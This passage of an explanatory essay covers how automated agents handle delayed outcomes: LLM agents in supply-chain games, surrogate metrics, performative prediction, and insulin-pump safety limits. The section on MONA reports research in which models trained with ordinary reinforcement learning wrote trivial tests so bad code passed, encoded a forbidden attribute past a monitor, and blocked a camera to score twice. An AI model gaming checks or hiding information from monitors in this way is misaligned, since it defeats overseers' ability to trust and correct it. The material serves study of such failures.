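Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between runs *agent bullwhip*. The differences increase up the chain if, for example, the factory's order in week 15 has a larger variance across the 30 runs than the distributor's order in the same week. They increase over time if the factory's order has a larger variance in week 15 than in week 14. The Qwen agents showed both patterns. The retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, while the factory's varied widely, and more so in later weeks. Both patterns persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changing demand can't explain them.

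Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation in orders by asking the model for many answers per decision and using the most common one. With both 10 and 100 answers, the orders varied about as much as before. They attribute this to the way the model orders. It overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects goods already on the way, and a vote among answers with the same fault reproduces it. But this can't fully explain the result, since a bad rule applied consistently would give the same bad orders in every run. Some differences must have remained after the vote, and the supply chain then enlarged them.

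A simplified model in the same paper shows how quickly that can happen. Every company in it aims for a stock level based on a forecast, and updates the forecast after each order it receives. Let λ be the weight of the latest order in the forecast, and let θ be the delivery time plus one. The variance of orders then grows at each company by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a delivery time of three weeks and a λ of 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. Even if voting cut the variance of one agent's decision to a tenth, the next two companies would multiply it by about 11 (3.3 × 3.3) and undo the gain.

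Two other remedies did work. The first was a spending cap, an operating limit on the running total. Limiting total spending to twice total customer demand cut the Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and their worst result by 45%. In the 20-week game, a cap saved 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen. The cap blocked the huge orders the agents placed after running out of stock, but it did not improve their judgement. Its designers knew the total demand in advance, which a real company does not. A cap set too low would stop an agent from responding to a real rise in sales.

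The second remedy was further training by reinforcement learning on simulated games. In the version that worked best, the score for each order was the cost its agent incurred from that week to the end of the game, so an order that looked sensible at first but caused a glut five weeks later scored badly. One shared model learned from all four positions. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no further training. Companies that don't share their costs would therefore struggle to match the shared model's result.

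### How much of the supply line language models count

Language models seem to have more trouble with delay than with ordering itself. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested five models on several inventory problems. GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided the usual human errors when they placed one order for one selling period, but did poorly in the beer game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents in the beer game were short-sighted, much as people are, which contributed to the bullwhip effect.

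The typhoon study by Joo and colleagues, from November 2026, measured the error directly in four recent models. Its chain had an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, and the agents ordered every day for 40 days. The researchers used the records to estimate how much each agent cut its order when it had one more unit in stock, and how much when it had one more unit on the way. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of the supply line that the agent counted. The table compares each chain's cost with that of an *order-up-to* rule, a formula that counts the supply line in full.

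| Model | Share of the supply line counted | Cost above the order-up-to rule, normal weather |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% |

Three of the four models did better than Sterman's players, whose figure was 34%. Sonnet did worse, and when it played the retailer or the factory, it ordered slightly more when more stock was on the way.

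The difference raised costs when a storm approached. On day 11 the agents received a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing from day 17, and on day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. An order took four days to arrive, so only orders placed by day 12 could arrive before a closure. When the update raised the chance and the port then closed, the Terra, Sol and Opus chains ordered 5 to 12 fewer units over days 16 to 19 than in the same closure without a warning. The Sonnet chain ordered 31 more, although none of the importer's orders could arrive until the port reopened. On average across false alarms and real closures, the warning raised costs by 169 for the Sonnet chain and 62 for the Opus chain. The increases for Sol and Terra, 26 and 17, were too small to distinguish from chance.

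The study can't show that undercounting caused these losses. It compares only four models, on ten demand sequences, all with reasoning set to low effort. Opus counted about as much of its supply line as Sol, but its chain cost far more to run, mainly because it held more stock. Undercounting also didn't produce a bullwhip effect in normal weather, since all four chains' orders varied less than customer demand. Sonnet closed less than a tenth of any gap in its stock per day. Correcting that slowly leaves little room for overshoot even without a ledger, but it left the chain with too much stock.

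Agents can also create a bullwhip effect even when they appear to track the supply line. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran three small models in a similar chain. The models' written reasons often mentioned incoming shipments, but they let stock run down and then ordered in large lots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. The variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. Amar also reran games with identical settings, and in one case the supplier's bullwhip ratio rose from 8 to 134. Because runs can differ this much, a few games provide only weak evidence for comparing models.

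### Giving the agent a ledger

A ledger works well for a fixed formula. The order-up-to rule that Joo and colleagues used adds goods on order to stock on hand, subtracts unfilled customer orders, and orders enough to bring the total up to a fixed target of 20 units. Of these, 16 cover the demand expected during the four days before the order arrives, and 4 are safety stock. In calm conditions, a supply chain that followed this rule cost 594, and its orders varied only 6% to 19% more than customer demand. The chain that followed Sterman's rule cost 1,336. The two rules also have different targets and close gaps at different speeds, so the ledger doesn't account for the whole difference.

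Showing a language model the numbers is not enough to make it account for them. The prompts in the typhoon study included the quantity ordered but not yet received, and Sonnet still gave it little weight. Long and colleagues report that adding information to their agents' prompts about goods on the way helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, though they give no figures. Joo and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which the prompt gives the total of stock, unfilled orders and goods on the way, so that the agent does not have to calculate it.

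It would probably be more reliable to have ordinary software do the subtraction instead of the model. The model could still choose the target, while the software kept the ledger and rejected any order that would bring the combined stock and supply line above that target. The ledger would then set an operating limit that the agent could not override. In the example above, that limit would have blocked the second insulin dose, regardless of how the algorithm arrived at it.

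Orders can still swing when a company keeps a perfect ledger, because its target can move. The formula for Γ describes companies that count their supply line in full, yet their orders still grow more variable up the chain, by about 120 times over four companies in the example with a factor of 3.3 per company. If sales rise by one case a week and a company believes the rise will last, it raises its target by one case for every week of delivery time and orders all those cases at once. In Amar's chain, a scripted rule with a complete ledger and this kind of forecast amplified demand 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. Joo and colleagues' rule avoided this because its target never moved. A ledger therefore prevents an agent from correcting the same error twice, but it doesn't prevent the agent from mistaking a random fluctuation for a lasting change and overreacting to it.

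### When the assumed duration is wrong

A ledger also needs a rule for deleting entries. A warehouse can delete an order when the goods arrive, and a trading program can delete one when the exchange reports the trade. Nobody can observe when a dose of insulin stops acting, so a pump has to delete the dose on a schedule, which may be wrong.

Suppose insulin acts at a steady rate for five hours, but the pump is set for three. As before, one unit lowers glucose by 50, the first reading is 200 and the target is 100. The pump corrects once an hour and subtracts the insulin it calculates is still to act.

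| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 200 | 180 | 157 | 132 | 103 | 54 |
| Dose (units) | 2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

The first dose is exactly right. The later doses are each small and follow correctly from the pump's assumptions, but together they add 0.9 units of unneeded insulin and bring glucose down to 54. At hour 4, when the reading is almost on target, the pump has already delivered all the insulin that will take it too low.

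The opposite mistake occurs when the insulin acts for three hours but the pump counts it as active for five. The first dose brings glucose to 100 by hour 3, and the pump adds nothing. Then a snack raises glucose to 160. The pump should give 1.2 units, but its ledger still includes 0.8 units that have finished acting, so it gives only 0.4. Glucose stays too high until the old entry expires. This is the safer of the two mistakes, because the pump can add insulin later but can't remove it. In the water tank, where the program could both fill and drain, the two mistakes were equally harmful.

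Deleting entries on arrival avoids the guess about duration, but an order that the supplier has lost stays in the ledger forever, so the company keeps waiting for goods that will never come. The company also still needs the delivery time to set its target. If deliveries in the typhoon study's chain took six days and the target stayed at 20, expected demand before each delivery would be 24, and stock would average 4 units below zero instead of 4 above. The orders would not start to swing, but the company would be short of stock most of the time.

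### Results that no ledger can list

A company knows how many cases it has ordered but not how many refunds a faulty product will lead to. It can only note that the number of refunds is still unknown and check again later. Two simulations from mid-2026 tested whether language-model agents do this.

In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) had seven models run a supermarket. The models set prices and chose suppliers, and deliveries, reviews and returns came in days later. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the store open for all 180 days. The researchers measured how often an agent that had dealt with a product acted on it again within seven days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 73% of products and GPT-5.5 for 44%, compared with 99% for a hand-written policy that had access to hidden data. Yet both models later attended to more than 99.5% of stockouts, returns and expired goods,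 about the same as the hand-written policy. This means they responded to visible problems but returned less often to decisions that had not yet caused a visible problem.

More follow-up did not lead to more profit, however. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, compared with 10,121 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 131,510 for the hand-written policy. Both models' figures are from their best runs, so their typical runs were probably worse.

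*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., July 2026) had eight models run an online shop for a simulated year. A sale tied up cash at once, while refunds and bad reviews came later and lowered the shop's rating, which reduced demand for all its products. In the runs the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad results to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. The best combination of model and agent software, Qwen3.7-Max with the Hermes framework, ended with 27% of the average net assets of three people who had never run an online shop.

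Many agents also did less as the year went on. Qwen3.7-Max under Hermes acted in 62% of its twice-daily decision windows in the first quarter and 37% in the last. The human players stayed active throughout. An agent that stops checking will miss late results even if someone has listed them for it.

Staying active doesn't help if the agent misunderstands what its actions do. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In the simulation, each product had its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The agent kept removing products, and the shop went from 47 listings on day 54 to 3 on day 322.

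## What the agent aims at while the outcome is unknown

Whoever trains an agent has to decide what counts as a good adjustment. The outcome that matters may be a year's profit or a patient's health in ten years, and the agent has to make its next change before that outcome is known. The trainers can reward it on an early proxy, such as this week's clicks, which is available in time but may favor adjustments that don't improve the outcome. Or they can wait, reward it on the outcome itself, and work out how much each past adjustment contributed.

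### Thirty changes and one result

Suppose a website has thirty pages. Each day an agent picks one of two layouts for a different page, and at the end of the month it learns only how many subscribers the site gained. Each right choice adds 10 subscribers to the monthly total, and each wrong one subtracts 10. Outside influences also make the total vary, with a standard deviation of 50.

A month that ends 60 above average could result from eighteen right choices and twelve wrong ones. Even if outside influences played no part, there are more than 86 million ways those right and wrong choices could be distributed among the pages.

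To learn more, the agent can vary its choices at random every month and compare the months when a page had one layout with the months when it had the other. The other 29 choices then act as noise with a variance of 29 × 10², or 2,900, and outside influences add 50², or 2,500. After M months, the standard error of one page's estimated effect is √(5,400/M). Reducing it to 5, half the size of the effect, takes 216 months, or 18 years. Analysing all thirty pages together removes the noise from the other choices but still takes at least 100 months. If the agent could see each page's effect on the day of the change, with the outside noise spread evenly over the month, it would need only four months, which is why early proxies are attractive.

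The agent can also test a rule instead of testing each choice separately. If it gives all thirty pages the simpler layout, and that layout is better for every page, the total rises by 300, which is obvious within a month. But the agent can't learn from this test which pages would have done better with the other layout.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which can make an agent effectively ignore a late outcome. If an insulin pump adjusts 288 times a day and the discount is 1% per step, a result one day away has about 6% of the weight of an immediate one, and a result one week away has almost none.

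Long and colleagues could train their ordering agents on delayed costs because a simulator can play thousands of games quickly. Where no faithful simulator exists, each delayed outcome takes months of real time to observe.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into a forecast of a late outcome. An analyst needs historical records that contain both, and an experiment that contains only the early measurements. From the records, the analyst estimates the expected late outcome for each pattern of early measurements. The analyst then calculates this forecast for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for the result to be correct:

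1. No hidden factor affects both who receives the treatment in the experiment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
2. Once the early measurements and people's background characteristics are known, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome. This is called *surrogacy*.
3. The early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the records and in the experiment.

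Surrogacy fails if part of a change's effect on the late outcome bypasses the early measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can also fail when a hidden factor influences both the early measurements and the late outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use a website more both this week and next year, so the records exaggerate how much an extra visit this week increases use next year. In the worst case, a change raises engagement and lowers retention while the surrogate index predicts that retention will rise.

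Companies nevertheless get useful answers from early measures. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index soon gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Most of the experts thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

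In the exceptions they list, though, the short-term effect was the opposite of the long-term one. When Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine Bing worse results, they put more effort into refining their searches at first, then gradually came back less often. An agent rewarded for the number of searches would have learned to make the results worse.

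### What changes when the agent optimises the proxy

The 95% figure describes changes that product teams mostly designed to improve the product. An agent trained on the proxy searches for anything that raises it, so it disproportionately finds changes whose proxy score overstates their true effect. If true effects and the proxy's errors vary equally, a change that scores 10 has a true effect of 5 on average.

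A designer could correct for that by halving every score. No fixed correction works when the agent's actions break the link between the proxy and the outcome. One of the workshop's participants gave the example of a platform that notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then starts sending notifications every seven days. Suppose that in the records, users who returned on day 7 were 40 percentage points more likely to remain on day 60, mostly because they liked the product. If notifications bring back an extra 10% of users on day 7, the index forecasts a gain of 4 points in retention. But the notifications haven't made anyone like the product more, so the true gain may be zero, or negative if people find them annoying, even though the index was accurate before the agent began to act on it.

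Sigerson and colleagues also warn that forecasts from a surrogate index often have much narrower error margins than direct measurements of the outcome, because the forecasts' margins leave out the chance that the conditions don't hold. An automated rule that acts whenever a result is statistically significant would therefore act too often.

### Google's study of advertising load

Google faced this problem when choosing how many ads to show beside its search results. Extra ads bring in money at once, but over the following months people may learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. Running a test for longer didn't isolate this effect, because seasonal shifts and changes to the system moved the immediate effect by more than the amount the researchers wanted to measure.

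Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to measure what users learn from the ads they see. After showing one group more ads for several months, they showed that group and a control group identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, they also showed the extra ads to a fresh random sample of users each day. These users saw the same kind of page as the long-term group that day, but only the long-term group had already seen extra ads for months.

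People's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, it moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an extra ad raises revenue by 5% at once, but ads blindness eventually lowers it by 8%, with half of that loss appearing in the first month. The 1% net gain after a month could mislead an agent into keeping the ad, which would eventually reduce revenue by 3%. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar half-life for the effect of ranking changes on daily use of social media.

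| Time since the ad was added | 1 week | 1 month | 6 weeks | 3 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | +5% | +5% | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Loss from ads blindness | −1.2% | −4% | −5% | −7% | −8% |
| Net effect on revenue | +3.8% | +1% | 0 | −2% | −3% |

If an agent adds one such ad every week and the effects add up, weekly revenue rises six times in a row and ends about 10% above its starting point. If the agent then stops, the pending losses bring revenue to 18% below that starting point.

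Even Google's studies, which usually lasted about three months, may be too short to detect some effects. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested.

### What a holdout group can reveal

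A *holdout group* is a random set of users who never receive the agent's changes. Comparing them with other users measures the combined effect of all the changes, which avoids the credit problem. In the example above, a holdout group would show that six successful weeks had led to an 18% loss, but only after some months, and it would not show which ad did the most harm.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users almost free of ads, assigning them at random when they sign up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 2022. Those with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. But the two groups valued Facebook about equally when offered money to give it up for a month, with a median of $31.04 for users with ads and $31.95 for those without. The holdout made both comparisons possible, but someone still had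 to decide which outcome mattered. An overseer who treated time spent as the long-run outcome would conclude that ads make the service worse for users, while the valuations show no clear harm.

Holdout groups deny some people improvements and require engineers to maintain an old version of the product. They also work badly when the agent's actions affect everyone. Hohnhold and colleagues note that splitting users into groups does not capture how advertisers respond. A single patient with an insulin pump cannot be split into treatment and holdout groups, so a clinician can only compare different periods in the same patient, or compare groups of patients.

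### When actions change the data

An agent's actions can change the people whose behaviour it learns from. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave this problem a formal framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If θ stands for the agent's settings and D(θ) for the data people generate when the agent uses them, retraining works like this:

θ(next) = the settings that do best on D(θ(now))

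Settings are *performatively stable* if retraining leaves them unchanged. They are *performatively optimal* if no other settings would do better on the data that those other settings would produce.

Suppose a site shows x ads per page and each earns a − x cents, where a is users' interest and x is subtracted because the ads compete for attention. After a few months, a settles at 12 − x. The agent measures a and sets x to a/2, which maximises the page's earnings, x(a − x), for that a. Starting from 2 ads, it moves to 5, then 3.5, then 4.25, and eventually settles at 4. Interest is then 8, and the page earns 16 cents.

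With 3 ads, the page would eventually earn 18 cents. But if the agent tries 3 ads for only a week, interest is still at 8 and the page earns 15 cents, so the agent goes back to 4. Every short test makes 4 ads look better, even though it is the worse setting. Showing 3 ads to a group of users for several months would reveal the mistake.

Perdomo and colleagues identified conditions under which retraining converges and under which stable settings are close to optimal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that many ordinary learning algorithms reach stability without such conditions. This makes runaway behaviour less of a concern, but an agent that has stopped changing, and whose forecasts match its data, may still have settings that are far from optimal.

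Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study agents that can improve their scores by changing their users. For example, a site might have 50 keen users who click on 10% of recommendations and 50 indifferent users who click on 2%, for an average of 6%. If poor recommendations drive away the indifferent users, the click rate rises to 10%, although the site has lost half its users and a sixth of its clicks. The agent may never discover this way to raise its score, but Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the learning algorithm or training method can expose a hidden incentive. An engineer who switches from weekly to yearly rewards might create such an incentive by accident.

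### Replacing the late outcome with an overseer's forecast

Training on late outcomes gives an agent a reason to learn plans that span many steps, including plans to corrupt the measurement itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that reason. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

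r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount applied to later ones. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, A:

r(t) + A(t)

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to do things that help a year later, provided the overseer can see why they would. Each adjustment gets its full score when the agent makes it, so nobody has to divide credit among past adjustments.

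Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward when the program passed the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

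In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged it. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

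The last environment was a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. An agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%.

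The method stopped working when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed model finish the job from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time for the fixed model to decode. A designer who tries to improve the overseer's forecasts by waiting for real results could bring the cheating back in the same way.

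MONA removes the incentive to combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan, but it does not stop a stream of small adjustments from adding up to harm by accident. These tests don't cover that gap. If each extra ad looks acceptable on its own, an overseer who judges them one at a time will approve all six. To prevent this, the overseer would have to consider the running total and the effects still pending.

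Nobody can score 288 adjustments a day by hand, so a practical version would also need a trained model to supply the approval. Heath tried this in the camera environment. With the best of the trained overseers, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most used a single random seed. An agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained approval is safe.

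### The case for training on outcomes

The strongest reason to train on late outcomes is that overseers can be wrong about the future. Before Google's long-term studies, an overseer who believed that more ads meant more revenue would have approved every increase in ads, and an agent trained with MONA would have learned the same mistake. An agent trained on revenue over a year could in principle have discovered the mistake.

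Approval also limits the agent to plans whose value its overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert whose forecasts supply the approval, but it is guaranteed to find the best policy only if those forecasts are ideal. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

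In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) raised a further objection with Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Overseers judge an action by imagining its results, so imagined results can fool them, as real ones can. The danger is greatest when they can foresee a good-looking result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. Lindner agreed that this could happen, for instance if a prediction market supplied the approval, but thought it unlikely when people use their own judgement. He also said the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations its developers had hoped for.

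Training on outcomes makes most sense when the agent can't tamper with the measurement and can make its mistakes in a simulator. It worked well in the supply-chain game, which met both conditions. An agent meets neither condition if it learns from real customers and can change who its customers are.

Google took an approach in between. Its researchers used the long-term studies to build a simple model that predicts lasting effects from ad quality, and the model then set the goal for the advertising system. The system could respond quickly to the early measure, while people revised that measure as delayed results came in. The researchers had very few data points because each one took about three months to collect. Such a model also becomes outdated as the product changes, so people have to keep running long experiments for as long as the agent keeps adjusting.

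## Limits and fallback modes in automated insulin delivery

Makers of automated insulin pumps rely on limits that apply whatever the algorithm calculates, and on simpler delivery modes for when the algorithm or its readings cannot be trusted. They do so because a pump has only five minutes between adjustments and data from only one wearer, whereas Google's researchers could spend three months measuring a single effect.

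### One control cycle

Pumps deliver insulin in two ways. *Basal* insulin is a slow background supply, and a *bolus* is a single larger dose, usually for a meal or to correct a high reading. MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology* describes how the 780G, a pump long sold under the Medtronic name, adjusts both automatically. Each cycle has roughly these steps:

1. The sensor sends a glucose reading, and the software checks that the reading is usable.
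2. The software estimates where glucose is heading, using recent readings and the insulin on board. For a meal bolus it looks four hours ahead.
3. It calculates a basal rate that aims for 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. If that rate is already at its maximum and glucose is above 120, it adds a correction bolus.
4. It applies the limits. For example, it reduces a meal bolus that would probably push glucose too low.
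5. The pump delivers the insulin and records it, so that the next cycle can take it into account.

Suppose the reading is 190 mg/dL, the correction target is 120, and one unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50. Closing the gap takes 1.4 units. Earlier doses have 0.9 units still to act, so the pump should add 0.5. If a limit allows only 0.3 units at a time, the pump gives 0.3 now and about 0.2 five minutes later. If the sensor was reading 25 mg/dL too high and the wearer needed no more insulin, the wearer still gets the full 0.5 units, with part of it delayed by five minutes.

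Some dosing errors come from wrong or missing data, and only the wearer knows the cause. In the technical guide for its newer Flex pump, MiniMed warns that paracetamol can make the sensor read too high, so that a pump working as designed gives too much insulin. The company advises wearers who take paracetamol to raise the glucose target to 150 mg/dL for up to eight hours and to use fingerstick readings for their boluses. Insulin from a syringe causes a similar problem because the pump has no record of it. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* tells wearers not to inject insulin while they use the pump, since the system may then deliver too much.

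### Who controls what

Most current systems are *hybrid closed loops*, in which the pump adjusts insulin by itself between meals, but the wearer announces each meal and approves a bolus for it. In a *fully closed loop*, the wearer announces nothing. A hybrid system divides control roughly as follows.

| | What they control |
|---|---|
| Wearer | Announces meals, raises the target before exercise, enters fingerstick readings, answers alarms, and can turn the automation off |
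| Clinician, with the wearer | Chooses the glucose target, the insulin per gram of carbohydrate, the time for which the pump counts insulin as active, and the basal rates for manual mode |
| Manufacturer | Writes the algorithm, sets the ceiling on automatic delivery, and decides when the pump must leave automatic mode |

A setting may apply in one mode but not another. In manual mode, the 780G never exceeds a maximum basal rate chosen by the wearer or clinician. According to MiniMed, that maximum has no effect on automatic delivery, so a clinician who lowered it as a precaution would limit only the fallback mode. The time for which insulin counts as active applies in both modes. On the Flex, it can be set from two to eight hours, with a default of four, and setting it too short can cause doses to stack.

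Safe use also depends on the wearer. Tandem says its Mobi pump is not for people who can't or won't count carbohydrates, test their glucose as advised and see a clinician regularly, or who can't see or hear the alarms well enough to recognise them.

### When the pump leaves automatic mode

The Flex has several timers that run whatever the algorithm calculates.

| Condition | Time limit | What follows |
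|---|---|---|
| Automatic delivery stays at its maximum | 7 hours | The pump asks for a fingerstick reading and switches to a fixed basal rate |
| Automatic delivery stays at its minimum | 3 or 6 hours, depending on individual conditions | The same |
| No sensor readings arrive | 30 minutes | The pump alerts the wearer and uses the fixed basal rate |
| The pump runs on the fixed basal rate | 4 hours | It leaves automatic mode |
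| The wearer has suspended all insulin | 4 hours | It leaves automatic mode |

In seven hours at maximum delivery, a pump makes 84 adjustments, each within the limit, so a limit on single doses would not trigger a check. A pump that stays at its maximum for that long has stopped responding to the size of the error, since it would give the same amount if glucose were even higher. The wearer may be ill, the tube may be blocked, or the sensor may be reading too high. Illness calls for more insulin and a high sensor reading calls for less, but the pump's own data can't show which is the cause. The pump therefore prompts the wearer for a measurement from a different instrument.

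The pump allows maximum delivery for longer than minimum delivery, even though too much insulin does harm sooner than too little. One possible reason is that glucose can actually stay high for most of a day, such as during an infection, and interrupting delivery early would then cut off insulin the wearer needs. Minimum delivery may be close to none, which is hard to justify for six hours based on one sensor's readings.

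If nobody enters a reading, up to eleven hours can pass between the start of maximum delivery and the return to manual mode. Most of the protection comes earlier, when the pump switches to a fixed rate after seven hours. The pump estimates this rate from past insulin delivery and glucose, choosing it to keep the risk of low glucose small, and makes no automatic corrections while using it.

The four-hour limit is fairly recent. The older 770G left automatic mode after 90 minutes at the equivalent fixed rate, and also whenever a high-glucose alert occurred, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* gives four hours for the 780G and lists no exit for high glucose. The limit on Tandem's t:slim X2 is only 20 minutes. A longer limit means more time without feedback, but a shorter one sends the wearer back to manual mode more often, on basal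 rates that may be months old. Returning to automatic mode then takes a fingerstick. Four hours also leaves time to replace a failed sensor and let the new one warm up.

In manual mode the Flex can still stop insulin when glucose is low or falling, but only for up to two hours. Basal delivery then resumes, even if glucose is still low. If the wearer doesn't answer the alert, the pump cannot stop delivery automatically again for another four hours, so a sleeping wearer goes without basal insulin for at most two hours in six. This limit prevents a faulty low reading from cutting off insulin all night. MiniMed warns that prolonged under-delivery can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. But restarting insulin is risky if the wearer's glucose really is low. In an emergency the system depends on other people, so after ten minutes without an answer it displays a message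 asking whoever sees it to call for help.

### Commands that expire

People with diabetes have also built their own systems by combining commercial pumps and sensors with open-source software. In many of these systems, the algorithm runs on a phone or small computer and sends commands to the pump by radio, so the pump may lose contact just after being told to deliver insulin at an unusually high rate.

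OpenAPS, the project that produced the algorithm many of these systems use, deals with this by letting every command expire. The software sets a temporary basal rate, typically for 30 minutes, and normally replaces it a few minutes later. If the phone's battery dies, the last temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to its programmed rate without needing to detect a fault.

A lost connection can add at most the difference between the temporary and programmed rates, multiplied by the duration of the command. With a programmed rate of 1 unit an hour and a temporary rate of 4, a 30-minute command can add 1.5 units, enough to lower glucose by 75 mg/dL in the wearer above. An eight-hour command could add 24 units. A duration shorter than 30 minutes would reduce the excess further, but brief interruptions would then end more correct commands.

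When a temporary rate expires, the pump returns to its programmed rate, which protects the wearer only if the programmed rate is safe at that moment. When glucose is falling, the software may set the temporary rate to zero, but that command also expires, and the pump then resumes the programmed rate.

The default can also cause errors in the record of delivered insulin. Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* that the algorithm in Trio, an open-source system, sometimes lost the record of a temporary command and counted the programmed rate as delivered. In one case they replayed, the lost command had set the rate to zero. The software therefore counted insulin that the wearer never received, underestimated the wearer's sensitivity to insulin, and eventually gave a half-unit bolus that the corrected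 version did not give.

### Taking the meal announcement away

When a meal is announced, the pump can deliver insulin before glucose starts to rise. MiniMed recommends taking the bolus 15 to 20 minutes before eating. A fully closed loop can detect the meal only from rising glucose readings, so it starts late with insulin that is already slow to act. According to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*, Marc Breton said at a 2026 conference that insulin under the skin has difficulty matching the speed of the rise after a meal, and Gregory Forlenza said that present insulins are still too slow to do without anticipatory doses altogether. Both worked on FCL@Home, the multicentre randomised trial of a fully automated system in type 1 diabetes described in *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour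 and colleagues, 2026).

In the CLOSE IT trial, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) tested how stopping meal announcements affects glucose control. Adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source system and announced their meals for twelve weeks. The trial then randomly assigned 73 of them to continue or stop announcing meals for another twelve weeks. The main outcome was *time in range*, the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, over the last two weeks. It fell from 69% to 66% in those who stopped and from 70% to 69% in those who continued. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 1.7).

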